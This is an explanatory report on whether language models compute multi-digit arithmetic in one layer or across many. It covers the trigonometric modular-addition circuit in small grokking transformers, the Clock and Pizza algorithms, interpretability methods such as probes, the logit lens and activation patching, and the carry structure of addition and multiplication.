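# Compiled versus simulated computation in language models: is multi-digit arithmetic stored in one layer or computed across the network?

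## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text, and in learning to do so they pick up some arithmetic. Given the prompt "457+346=", an open model such as Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, will normally continue with "803", although no engineer wrote an addition routine into it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that examines the internals of trained networks to find out how they produce their outputs, have spent several years looking for the routine that such models learn. Among other things, they want to know whether it is in one layer of the network or spread over many.

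The answer is fairly clear for a far smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind almost all current language models) solely on addition modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 50 give 37. Each input had the form "a b =", with both numbers from 0 to 112. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. The researchers examined its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and found that it used trigonometry to compute the answers.

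Llama 3 is very different from this network. The version with 8 billion weights has 32 layers and was trained on text about a wide range of subjects. Only the prompt "457+346=" indicates that it should add. If the prompt is "457-346=", the same weights have to produce 111.

### Compiled and simulated computation

This report uses two informal names for this contrast, neither of which is an established technical term. *Compiled computation* is an algorithm fixed in a network's weights that computes the answer from the operands in one or a few identifiable layers. *Simulated computation* is a procedure that a general model selects based on its prompt and carries out over many layers or written steps. "Compile" also has a related technical sense. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer. The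 modular-addition network is not compiled in that sense, because it learned its weights from examples.

The names also run together three questions that can have different answers:

1. How many layers does a run of the procedure take?
2. Do the weights that carry it out serve one task or many?
3. Does the prompt select the procedure?

The modular-addition network uses one layer, does one task and involves no selection, but these three properties need not occur together. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a small group of units in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that adds the numbers both in plain sums and in questions such as "what month is six months after August?". This is a short step inside a general model, and several tasks share its weights. Small transformers can share weights in this way too. According to *Assign and Add*, a study of networks that combine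 variable assignment with modular addition, the same component does the adding whether the numbers appear directly in the input or are supplied through a variable.

A language model holds every algorithm it learns in its weights, so describing one kind of arithmetic as "in the weights" and the other as "worked out on the fly" does not distinguish them. Llama's weights, for example, stay the same from one prompt to the next, and whatever it does with "457+346=" follows from them and the prompt.

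Most of the evidence comes from open models of roughly 2 to 14 billion weights, because researchers need access to a model's internal states. Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that their mechanism exists outside Llama-3.1-8B. Any conclusions about much larger or closed models are extrapolated from these smaller open ones.

### From prompt to answer

A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, digits or groups of digits from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers in models of this size. A *forward pass* runs the input through all the layers and produces one output token. To write a longer answer, the model appends that token to the input and runs another forward pass.

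Each position in the text has its own running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer does this in two stages. Leaving out some rescaling, and with $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write them as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

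*Attention* moves information between positions. In the models discussed here, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position's vector separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's *neurons*. Llama-3.1-8B has about 14,000 neurons in each layer.

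After the last layer, an output matrix called the *unembedding* converts the residual stream into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are called *logits*. The first answer token comes from the logits at the *last position*, which is the position of the prompt's final token. In "457+346=", that token is the equals sign.

This layout limits where the addition can happen. The vector at the equals sign starts with information only about the equals sign and its place in the text, so attention has to bring in 457 and 346 before an MLP at that position can combine them. A single layer has one attention stage followed by one MLP, so one layer can be enough if the operands are already in a usable form. The sum can't be computed at the position of "457", because 346 comes later. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers and can't loop back, so a procedure with more successive steps than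 the layers allow has to continue in written tokens.

### Number tokens and the task they set

How a model splits numbers into tokens determines what it has to compute in one pass. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists 10, 11 and 12 as one token each in Llama 3 but two tokens each in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one to three digits, while Qwen and the early Llama versions split numbers into single digits.

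Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modular Arithmetic* that the important difference is in the output. Llama 3 receives "457+346=" as four tokens and must produce "803" in one forward pass. Gemma 2 receives it as eight tokens and produces "8" first, then "0" and "3" in later passes. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model learn different arithmetic tasks in training.

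Gemma's task is shorter but not always easier. In 457+346, the units give 13, so 1 carries into the tens. The tens then give 5+4+1=10, so 1 carries into the hundreds, and the hundreds digit is 8 instead of 7. The first digit therefore depends on the last column. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested how much of the result is present inside such models while they produce the hundreds digit. In Gemma and Mistral, both single-digit models, they could recover the units digit with an accuracy below 0.24 at every layer, compared with about 0.1 for guessing. They recovered the tens digit notably more accurately. In Llama 3, they could recover all three digits well. They conjecture that the single-digit models take account of only one column beyond the digit they are producing. If so, 457+346 is a hard case for them, because the tens digits add up to 9 and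 whether 1 carries into the hundreds depends on the units column.

Llama 3.1 8B can give the whole answer in one pass only when the answer is below 1000. *IGC* (2025), a paper on adding a calculator module to the model, describes how Llama splits long numbers from the left into groups of three digits. The answer to 457+846, 1303, therefore becomes "130" and "3", and the first answer token leaves out the units digit. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues kept every result in their experiments between 100 and 999. A statement that "the answer" is present at some layer can therefore mean the full sum for Llama 3, but usually means the leading digit for Gemma 2.

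### Reading a hidden state: probes and the logit lens

A *linear probe* is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors without changing the model. It takes the residual stream $h$ at some layer and position and computes $Wh + b$, with $W$ and $b$ fitted so that the output matches a chosen quantity, such as the tens digit of the sum. A quantity is *readable* at a layer if a linear probe recovers it well above chance on examples it wasn't trained on. Probing each layer shows where the quantity becomes readable.

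A good probe score doesn't show that the model uses the quantity. The probe may pick up something correlated with it or leftovers that no later layer reads, or it may do part of the computation itself. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the usual argument for keeping probes linear, which is that a more complex probe may infer features the network never uses. In arithmetic, even a linear probe can do some of the computation. If the residual stream holds 457 along one direction and 346 along another, a probe trained to predict the size of the result can get 803 by taking a weighted sum of the two. Single digits of the answer are a better target, because they wrap round at 10 and no weighted sum of the operands reproduces them. The literature that Barez and colleagues survey includes a useful check called the control task, in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels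 to see how much of its accuracy remains.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, give a worked case of a probe pointing the wrong way. They trained ten-layer transformers to report one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B,$$

so that $N=255$, $B=16$, $D=0$ gives 15. The networks got 99.83% of unseen combinations of number and base right. The formula suggests an order of work: compute $B^D$, divide, round down, take the remainder. Probes seemed to confirm it. At the token that holds $D$, a linear probe recovered the quotient $N/B^D$ almost perfectly, accounting for 96% of its variance.

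Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions receive from that token with the corresponding values from a second prompt. If the quotient travels along this route, a second prompt with a different $N$ or $B$ should change the answer, but it never did. When only $D$ differed, the network gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. So the answer positions took $D$ from that token, even though the quotient was also readable there. Probes could recover the quotient to a substantial degree from the same networks even before training. The result covers only one route, and the answer positions might still compute their own quotient, since Darade and Thorat did not analyze that part of the computation. But it does show that a value can be readable at a token without being passed on from it.

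The *logit lens* needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, $W_U h_\ell$, which gives the token the model would rank highest if it skipped the remaining layers. If "803" ranks first at some layer, the answer is present there in the format the output uses, but this doesn't establish that later layers rely on it. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because middle layers may hold the answer in a format that the unembedding doesn't fit, and the lens then produces nonsense where a probe would succeed. The tuned lens addresses this by learning a separate conversion for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final prediction, and Barez and colleagues caution that it can hide the intermediate steps. The logit lens therefore tends to detect an answer at a late layer, while a probe can detect it too early.

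### Changing a hidden state: ablation, patching and alignment search

To find out what a model uses, one has to interfere with it. *Ablation* removes a neuron, a direction or a layer's contribution, typically by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measures the loss in performance. For a single direction $w$ the operation is

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

which deletes whatever $h$ contains along $w$ and leaves the rest. A large drop in accuracy shows that the model, as it stands, needs the part. It doesn't show what the part does, and some of the damage can come from pushing the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. The absence of a drop is weak evidence too, because a second pathway may do the same work.

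Ablation can also keep the suspected part and remove its neighbours. Feucht and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%. Within that MLP, the 28 neurons are therefore necessary and close to sufficient. Both tests left every other layer intact, so they don't show what the rest of the network contributes.

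*Activation patching* replaces an internal state with the state from another prompt and tests whether the answer changes to match. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues give an example with the prompts 347+231= (answer 578) and 261+512= (answer 773). From the second prompt into the first, they copy only the activations of neurons that they have tied to the units digit. The predicted output is 573, with the hundreds and tens from the first sum and the units from the second. Llama 3 8B switched to the predicted kind of hybrid in 51% of their addition pairs. A hybrid answer is good evidence that the patched neurons affect the units digit, since neither prompt would produce it alone.

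If a patch changes the answer, the replaced state carries something the answer depends on, but the model did not necessarily compute it there. Replacing the entire residual stream at the last position just before the output always makes the answer follow the second prompt, because the result has already reached that position. Similarly, a patch in an early layer can change the answer by supplying a different operand. Locating a computation therefore requires tracking how the quantities a patch can control change from one layer to the next.

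*Distributed alignment search* makes such comparisons more precise. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it for quantities that a network spreads over many neurons. The researcher first writes down a simple causal model, for instance "operand, operand, sum". An optimiser then searches for a small subspace of the residual stream, given by a matrix $R$ with orthonormal columns, such that patching within the subspace alone has the effect the causal model predicts. With $h_o$ from the original prompt and $h_c$ from the other one, Feucht and colleagues write the patched state as

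$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o).$$

Suppose the original prompt asks which month is two months after April, and the other asks which is six months after October. If the subspace holds the starting month and nothing else that affects the answer, the patched model should answer "December", two months after October. *Interchange accuracy* is the share of patches that produce the predicted answer.

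A high score shows that the subspace controls the answer as the quantity would, but it does not guarantee that the quantity exists there as a single thing. In a language task, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a subspace that matched "the first word entails the second" perfectly, but it split into parts that encoded the identities of the words. In arithmetic, a subspace could similarly seem to encode the sum when it really contains the two operands side by side. The search is also an optimisation, and Barez and colleagues note that a sufficiently flexible one can match a causal model to a network with random weights. This is a reason to keep the transformation linear and the subspace small. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a further doubt, whether explanations of this kind are unique, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*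 (2025) examines another, that patches can put a network into states unlike its natural ones.

### What would count as evidence

The case for "one layer" is strongest if patches can swap each operand separately, but not the sum, just before a single MLP, and only the sum just after it. Ablating neurons in that MLP should then destroy addition, and the later layers should only convert the result into an output token. Ideally, researchers could also explain why the weights perform addition, as Nanda and colleagues did for their small network.

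If the model computes arithmetic across the network, partial results such as a units digit, a carry or the rough size of the sum should appear at one depth, and later layers should depend on them to compute further results. Changing a partial result should then change the final answer in the expected way. Finding arithmetic neurons in many layers is weaker evidence, because ten layers could each add a little to the same answer without computing it in ten steps.

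A mixed result is also possible, in which one MLP performs the addition, many earlier layers fetch and encode the operands, and many later layers prepare the output. Whether this counts as one layer or many depends on how much of the path from prompt to answer is considered arithmetic. An answer that becomes readable only late in the network is consistent with all of these accounts. The computation may be long, it may be short but start late because attention delivers the operands late, or the result may be present for several layers in a form that the chosen method cannot read.

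## Modular addition held in one layer of a small network

The idea that one layer's weights can hold a complete arithmetic algorithm comes largely from the modular-addition transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered. It is the clearest example of compiled computation because they could trace the calculation from the two input numbers to the output scores and check each step against the weights.

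### Training and grokking

The network represents each token as a vector of 128 numbers. Its one layer has four parallel attention operations, called *heads*, and an MLP with 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set of about 3,800 pairs. They used *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update. A weight therefore stays large only if reducing the training error keeps requiring it to be large.

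The network soon answered all its training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until around 10,000 epochs, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several algorithmic tasks. Studies use different cut-offs for grokking. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts a run if its test accuracy first passes 95% at least 500 epochs after its training accuracy reaches 100%.

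### The algorithm step by step

The learned algorithm represents numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. For a modulus $p$ and a whole-number frequency $k$, the number $n$ is at the angle $2\pi kn/p$. The algorithm adds two numbers by adding their angles. A full turn returns to the starting point, so a sum of $p$ or more wraps around without a separate step for the remainder.

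Write $w_k$ for $2\pi k/p$, so that the two numbers sit at the angles $\theta_a = w_k a$ and $\theta_b = w_k b$. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, supplies the sine and cosine of each angle. Attention and the MLP then combine them according to the angle-addition identities:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

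The combined angle $\theta_a+\theta_b$ equals $w_k(a+b)$, which is the position of the sum.

Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder. The network computes it for several frequencies and adds the results.

A network can score each candidate $c$ easily because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants that the output weights can store. Combining $a$ and $b$ is harder because it requires multiplying something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$, which no weighted sum of the two can do. An attention head can do this because it multiplies what it copies from a position by an attention weight that can itself depend on the inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that each head's attention weight was close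 to 0.5 plus a combination of sines and cosines of $a$ and $b$ at a single frequency, a formula that accounted for about 98% to 99% of the variance. Two of the four heads produce the required products this way. The other two mainly amplify the sines and cosines, and the MLP completes the combination.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Take $p=7$, $a=3$, $b=5$ and the single frequency $k=1$, so that each number is one seventh of a turn. The cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for 5. The identities give

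$$\cos(w(a+b)) = (-0.90)(-0.22) - (0.43)(-0.97) \approx 0.62,$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = (0.43)(-0.22) + (-0.90)(-0.97) \approx 0.78.$$

These are the cosine and sine of one seventh of a turn, which is the position of 1. Candidate 1 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62, and the other four score below zero. The answer is 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7.

### Why several frequencies

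With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours sit much closer together. The correct answer still scores 1, but the next-best answers score $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.9985$, a margin of only about 0.0015. Changing the frequency $k$ does not widen the margin because 113 is prime, so a different $k$ only rearranges the same 113 positions among the candidates.

The rearrangement is useful, though, because the wrong answers that score high differ from one frequency to another. At frequency 14, a candidate 8 away from the correct answer scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. A candidate 16 away scores high on both waves (0.994 and 0.961), but its score at frequency 52 is negative. The trained network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal strength, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer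 2.59.

The margin matters because the network turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so its confidence depends on the gap between scores. Its final *loss*, the error measure that training reduces, was about $2.4\times10^{-7}$. With one frequency, the network would have to multiply the cosine by roughly 10,000 to reach that loss. With the five frequencies at equal strength, a multiplier of about 7 is enough. Large multipliers need large weights, which weight decay discourages.

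### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Frequencies $k$ and $113-k$ are equivalent, so the network could have used 56 distinct frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found only six with a sizeable presence in the embedding matrix, and five of these mattered later in the network. The matrix from the MLP's neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder had under 0.55% of the matrix's overall size.

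They then projected the MLP's activations onto the ten directions. If the network uses this algorithm, the projections should follow $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. These functions explained 93% to 98% of the variance in each direction. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

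Ablation tested whether the network depends on these parts.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | $7.2\times10^{-8}$ |
| Replace the output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | $4.7\times10^{-8}$ |

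Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. Keeping only the hypothesised parts improves the network's performance. This is strong evidence for the hypothesis, since replacing the original computation with a description that missed an important part should make performance worse. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, showed the same pattern, although each used a different set of three or four frequencies.

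This case meets the standard for a one-layer computation better than any other, but "one layer" has to include the attention stage, where the multiplication starts. The circular encoding comes from the embedding matrix, before the layer begins. The case shows that a single layer can hold the whole algorithm. Because the network has no other layers, it doesn't show whether training would concentrate the algorithm in one layer of a deeper network.

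### The algorithm forms before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for the algorithm at earlier points in training. They measured the loss with only those frequencies kept in the output scores, and the loss on the training pairs with only those frequencies removed.

For about the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its training pairs, and removing the five frequencies did not hurt performance. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the network shifted from memorised answers to the general algorithm. Removing the frequencies hurt performance more and more, even though accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. The test loss fell sharply only after this shift, as the weights shrank sharply too. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical groups, attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which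 interferes with the general algorithm until weight decay has removed enough of it.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) found the algorithm even earlier in training, in a 256-neuron MLP with no attention that was trained on addition modulo 97. Most neurons' input weights follow a square wave, which switches between two values, rather than a smooth sine. Swaroop read off each neuron's main frequency and its phases (how far its waves are shifted) and built an idealised network from these numbers alone. When the original network had just fitted 99% of its training pairs, it got less than 0.01% of unseen pairs right, while the idealised network built from it got 81%.

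The most extreme result came from a network that never generalised because Swaroop had replaced 30% of its training labels with wrong ones. It scored 0.23% on unseen pairs, while its idealised version scored 95.5%. Part of the improvement comes from Swaroop's knowledge of the algorithm, because the idealised template supplies clean wave shapes and gives every neuron the same strength. But the frequencies and phases came from the original weights, so those weights must already have held much of the solution.

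The timing of the jump remains disputed. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) lists several proposed explanations, including the gradual shrinking of the weights and competition between memorising circuits and more efficient ones. The order of events matters more for locating the computation, because the algorithm can be in the weights long before the network's answers show it.

### Clock and Pizza

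Networks that arrange numbers on a circle in their embeddings can add them in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and compared two of them. One was a standard one-layer transformer. The other had constant attention weights, so its attention could add vectors but not multiply them. Both networks learned the task and arranged numbers on circles, but they computed the sum differently.

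The standard transformer used the angle-addition method, which Zhong and colleagues call the *Clock* algorithm. The network with constant attention used one they call *Pizza*. It starts from the midpoint between the two embedded numbers:

$$\tfrac12(\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network therefore has to find out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices. Because a midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, the network has to ignore its sign, and it has to double the half-angle to recover $a+b$. Absolute values do both, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. An MLP can easily build an absolute value from two neurons that each set negative inputs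 to zero. The resulting score is

$$Q_{abc} \approx \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The Clock score lacks the first factor, so unlike the Pizza score, it is the same for every pair with the same sum. With $p=7$ and one frequency, 4+4, 3+5 and 6+2 all have the answer 1. A Clock gives that answer a score of 1 in all three cases, while a Pizza gives it 1 for 4+4, 0.62 for 3+5 and 0.22 for 6+2. The Pizza score falls because the midpoint moves closer to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart, as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle.

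Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify the algorithms, measuring how much of the variation in the correct answer's score was unrelated to $a-b$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.85 for the standard transformer and 0.17 for the constant-attention network, as the formulas would suggest. When they kept only one circle at a time in the constant-attention network's embeddings, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its output scores and the Clock formula about 75%. That network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are not nearly opposite on another.

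Zhong and colleagues mixed normal and constant attention in varying proportions and found that networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of normal attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. The researchers think this is because extra width strengthens the MLP more than it strengthens attention.

Two later papers argue that the two algorithms differ less deeply than they appear to. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) treats both as approximations of a single geometric map, from pairs of points on two circles to a point on one circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. In a Pizza network from Zhong and colleagues, for example, neurons of frequency 15 respond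 to numbers about four apart (59/15). Each group of neurons narrows the answer to one such set of numbers, and several groups together leave one candidate.

This is a fair description of what the algorithms share, but they differ in where the addition happens. Clock multiplies in attention, while Pizza uses the MLP's nonlinearity. Many networks may use neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had clearly circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of those algorithms for later work.

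### What separately trained networks share

If the details vary from one training run to the next, a method that assumes no particular algorithm can help find what stays the same. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) searched for an *algorithmic core*, a small subspace of a layer's activations that is sufficient for the task (keeping only this subspace preserves performance) and necessary for it (removing it reduces performance to near chance). To find it, he looked for directions along which the activations vary a lot and to which the output is sensitive.

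Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53, each from a different random start. All three grokked at around epoch 800, and compact cores formed at the same time. He then fitted a linear map that describes how the second layer's core changes when the sum increases by 1. Before grokking the map had no clear structure, and at grokking it became a set of rotations. He thus recovered the circular picture without looking for sines and cosines. The three runs used different frequencies, as did the networks of Nanda and colleagues, but they shared the same kind of computation. The result concerns the state in the second layer, so it doesn't establish how much of the addition the first layer had already done.

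The cores also grew after the task was learned. With weight decay left on until epoch 20,000, they expanded from about 15 to 50 dimensions, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26 for this modulus. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed compact. It seems odd that a penalty on large weights should produce a more elaborate solution, but he has a simple explanation. Let $\alpha_k$ be the strength of frequency $k$ and $\psi_k$ its contribution to the margin between the correct answer and its rivals. If different frequencies use separate weights, training with weight decay approximately solves

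$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0} \sum_k \alpha_k^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k \alpha_k\psi_k \ge \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the margin required. The cheapest solution uses every frequency. With two equally useful frequencies, for instance, each needs only half the strength, and the sum of squares is half as large.

That argument fits with Nanda's networks using several frequencies, but less well with their keeping only three to five after 40,000 epochs. The two studies used different moduli and network depths, and it isn't clear which difference is responsible for the mismatch.

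The expanded cores also show why a harmless ablation is weak evidence. A few dimensions were still enough to do the task, but Schiffman had to remove many more to destroy performance.

### How narrow the conditions are

Grokking looks dependable in the networks described so far partly because their designers chose settings that produce it. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, a constraint that discourages overfitting. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and accuracy on seen and unseen pairs rose together.

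In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) repeated training from many random seeds to measure how often it succeeds. His transformer has two layers, vectors of 16 numbers and 11,856 weights. He counted a run as grokking if it reached 70% accuracy on held-out examples, a looser definition than the one in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. In his runs, generalisation came only shortly after memorisation.

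With 80% of the possible pairs for addition modulo 10 in the training set, 20% of runs succeeded without weight decay, 27% with weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. Nanda's network trained well at 1, so the useful range depends on the rest of the set-up. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also found that weight decay was the dominant factor and describes a narrow "Goldilocks zone" of suitable values. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) treats weight decay as a threshold for the formation of Fourier structure. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also matters. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 with different combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Depending on the combination, a network could grok, memorise without generalising, learn its training pairs and then lose them, or never fit them.

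Data coverage also had a sharp effect in Ootani's experiments. On the task $(a\cdot b+c\cdot d) \bmod 10$, none of five runs succeeded with 10% of all possible inputs in the training set, three did with 20%, and all five did with 40%. Modulo 7, all three runs succeeded with 10%. A larger modulus seems to need more coverage, although Ootani tested none above 10. But Schiffman's transformers failed to grok within 50,000 steps when the modulus was 17 or less, which he attributes to smaller moduli having fewer equivalent frequencies to use.

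Rounding errors alone could determine whether a network grokked. Ootani changed the number of processor threads, which alters only the order in which the computer adds up numbers, and the outcome flipped for 49 of 300 seeds. Almost as many runs gained grokking as lost it, so the overall rate barely changed. Claims about what a small network learns therefore need evidence from many runs. This includes claims about mechanism, since Ootani's successful networks did not place the digits on the clean circle that Nanda's analysis would suggest.

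### What the task made possible

Several features of the modular addition experiment by Nanda and colleagues favoured a compact solution. The network had only one task, so none of its weights had to serve another purpose, and weight decay could remove whatever did not help with addition. Each of the 113 numbers was a single token with its own vector, and the answer was one of the same 113 numbers, so there were no digit columns and no carries. Modular sums also wrap around, which suits the circle exactly, whereas ordinary sums keep growing. Training went through each of the network's training pairs 40,000 times. By comparison, there are a million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, and a language model is unlikely to be trained on a fixed share of them tens of thousands of times in general text.

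The grokking experiments varied data coverage, weight decay and training length. They mostly held the other conditions constant, so they can't show whether a network needs to have only one task or a task without carries.

Ootani tested the role of the small, closed input set more directly. He gave a single network 160 examples of $(a\cdot b+c\cdot d) \bmod 10$, and it failed in all ten runs, even when the examples included the intermediate results. He then trained two networks on 80 examples each, one for multiplication and one for addition, and chained them together. At the better weight-decay setting, all ten pairs passed the 70% threshold on the full task. The 160 examples cover 1.6% of the 10,000 possible inputs to the full task, but 80 examples cover 80% of the 100 possible inputs to each part. Some of the addition networks had mostly memorised their part and did much worse on inputs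 they had not seen, so high coverage can make a task solvable even when a network has not learned a general algorithm.

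## Multi-digit sums and products in networks trained or built for them

### What a carry adds

Ordinary sums, unlike those in the modular task, have digit columns, and a change in one column can affect every column to its left. For example, 457+342=799 and 457+346=803 differ only in the last digit of one operand, but their answers differ in every digit. The columns of the first sum add up to 7, 9 and 9, so nothing carries. In the second sum, a carry from the units passes through the tens to the hundreds.

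Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the operands' digits, $d_i$ for the answer's digit and $r_i$ for the carry out of column $i$. Then, with $r_{-1}=0$,

$$d_i = (a_i+b_i+r_{i-1}) \bmod 10, \qquad r_i = \left\lfloor \frac{a_i+b_i+r_{i-1}}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

In 457+346, $r_0=1$, $r_1=\lfloor(5+4+1)/10\rfloor=1$ and $d_2=4+3+1=8$.

A column whose digits sum to 10 or more always produces a carry, one whose digits sum to 8 or less never does, and one whose digits sum to 9 does so only if it receives a carry from the column to its right. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs sum to 9, so the chance that $k$ given columns all do so in a random problem is 1 in $10^k$. A network that mishandles long carry chains can therefore still get nearly all random problems right.

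### Columns in a product

Long multiplication also works by columns, but each column collects several products of digits. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) write the total for column $k$ as

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j,$$

and the answer's digits $c_k$ and carries $r_k$ as

$$c_k = (s_k + r_{k-1}) \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{s_k + r_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

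For 23×47, the digits are $a_1a_0=23$ and $b_1b_0=47$:

| Column $k$ | Products | $s_k$ | $s_k$ plus incoming carry | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3·7 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3·4 + 2·7 | 26 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 2·4 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From bottom to top, the digits give 1081.

A carry in a two-number sum is always 0 or 1, but in multiplication it can be much larger. In 9999×9999, the middle column contains four products and sends a carry of 35 to the next column. The middle digits of a product are the hardest to get right because they depend on the most digit pairs in their own column and on large carries from earlier columns.

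### What circuit theory requires

A person adding on paper works through the columns one after another, which might suggest that a network needs more layers for longer numbers. It doesn't, because a circuit can work out all the carries at the same time. A carry enters column $i$ exactly when some column $j$ to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to 9. Let $g_j$ be true when column $j$ adds up to 10 or more, and $p_m$ when column $m$ adds up to 9. The carry is then

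$$r_{i-1} = \bigvee_{j<i}\Big(g_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<m<i} p_m\Big),$$

where $\vee$ means "or" and $\wedge$ means "and". For the hundreds column of 457+346 this is $g_1 \vee (p_1 \wedge g_0)$. The tens don't reach 10 by themselves, but they add up to 9 and the units do reach 10, so a carry arrives.

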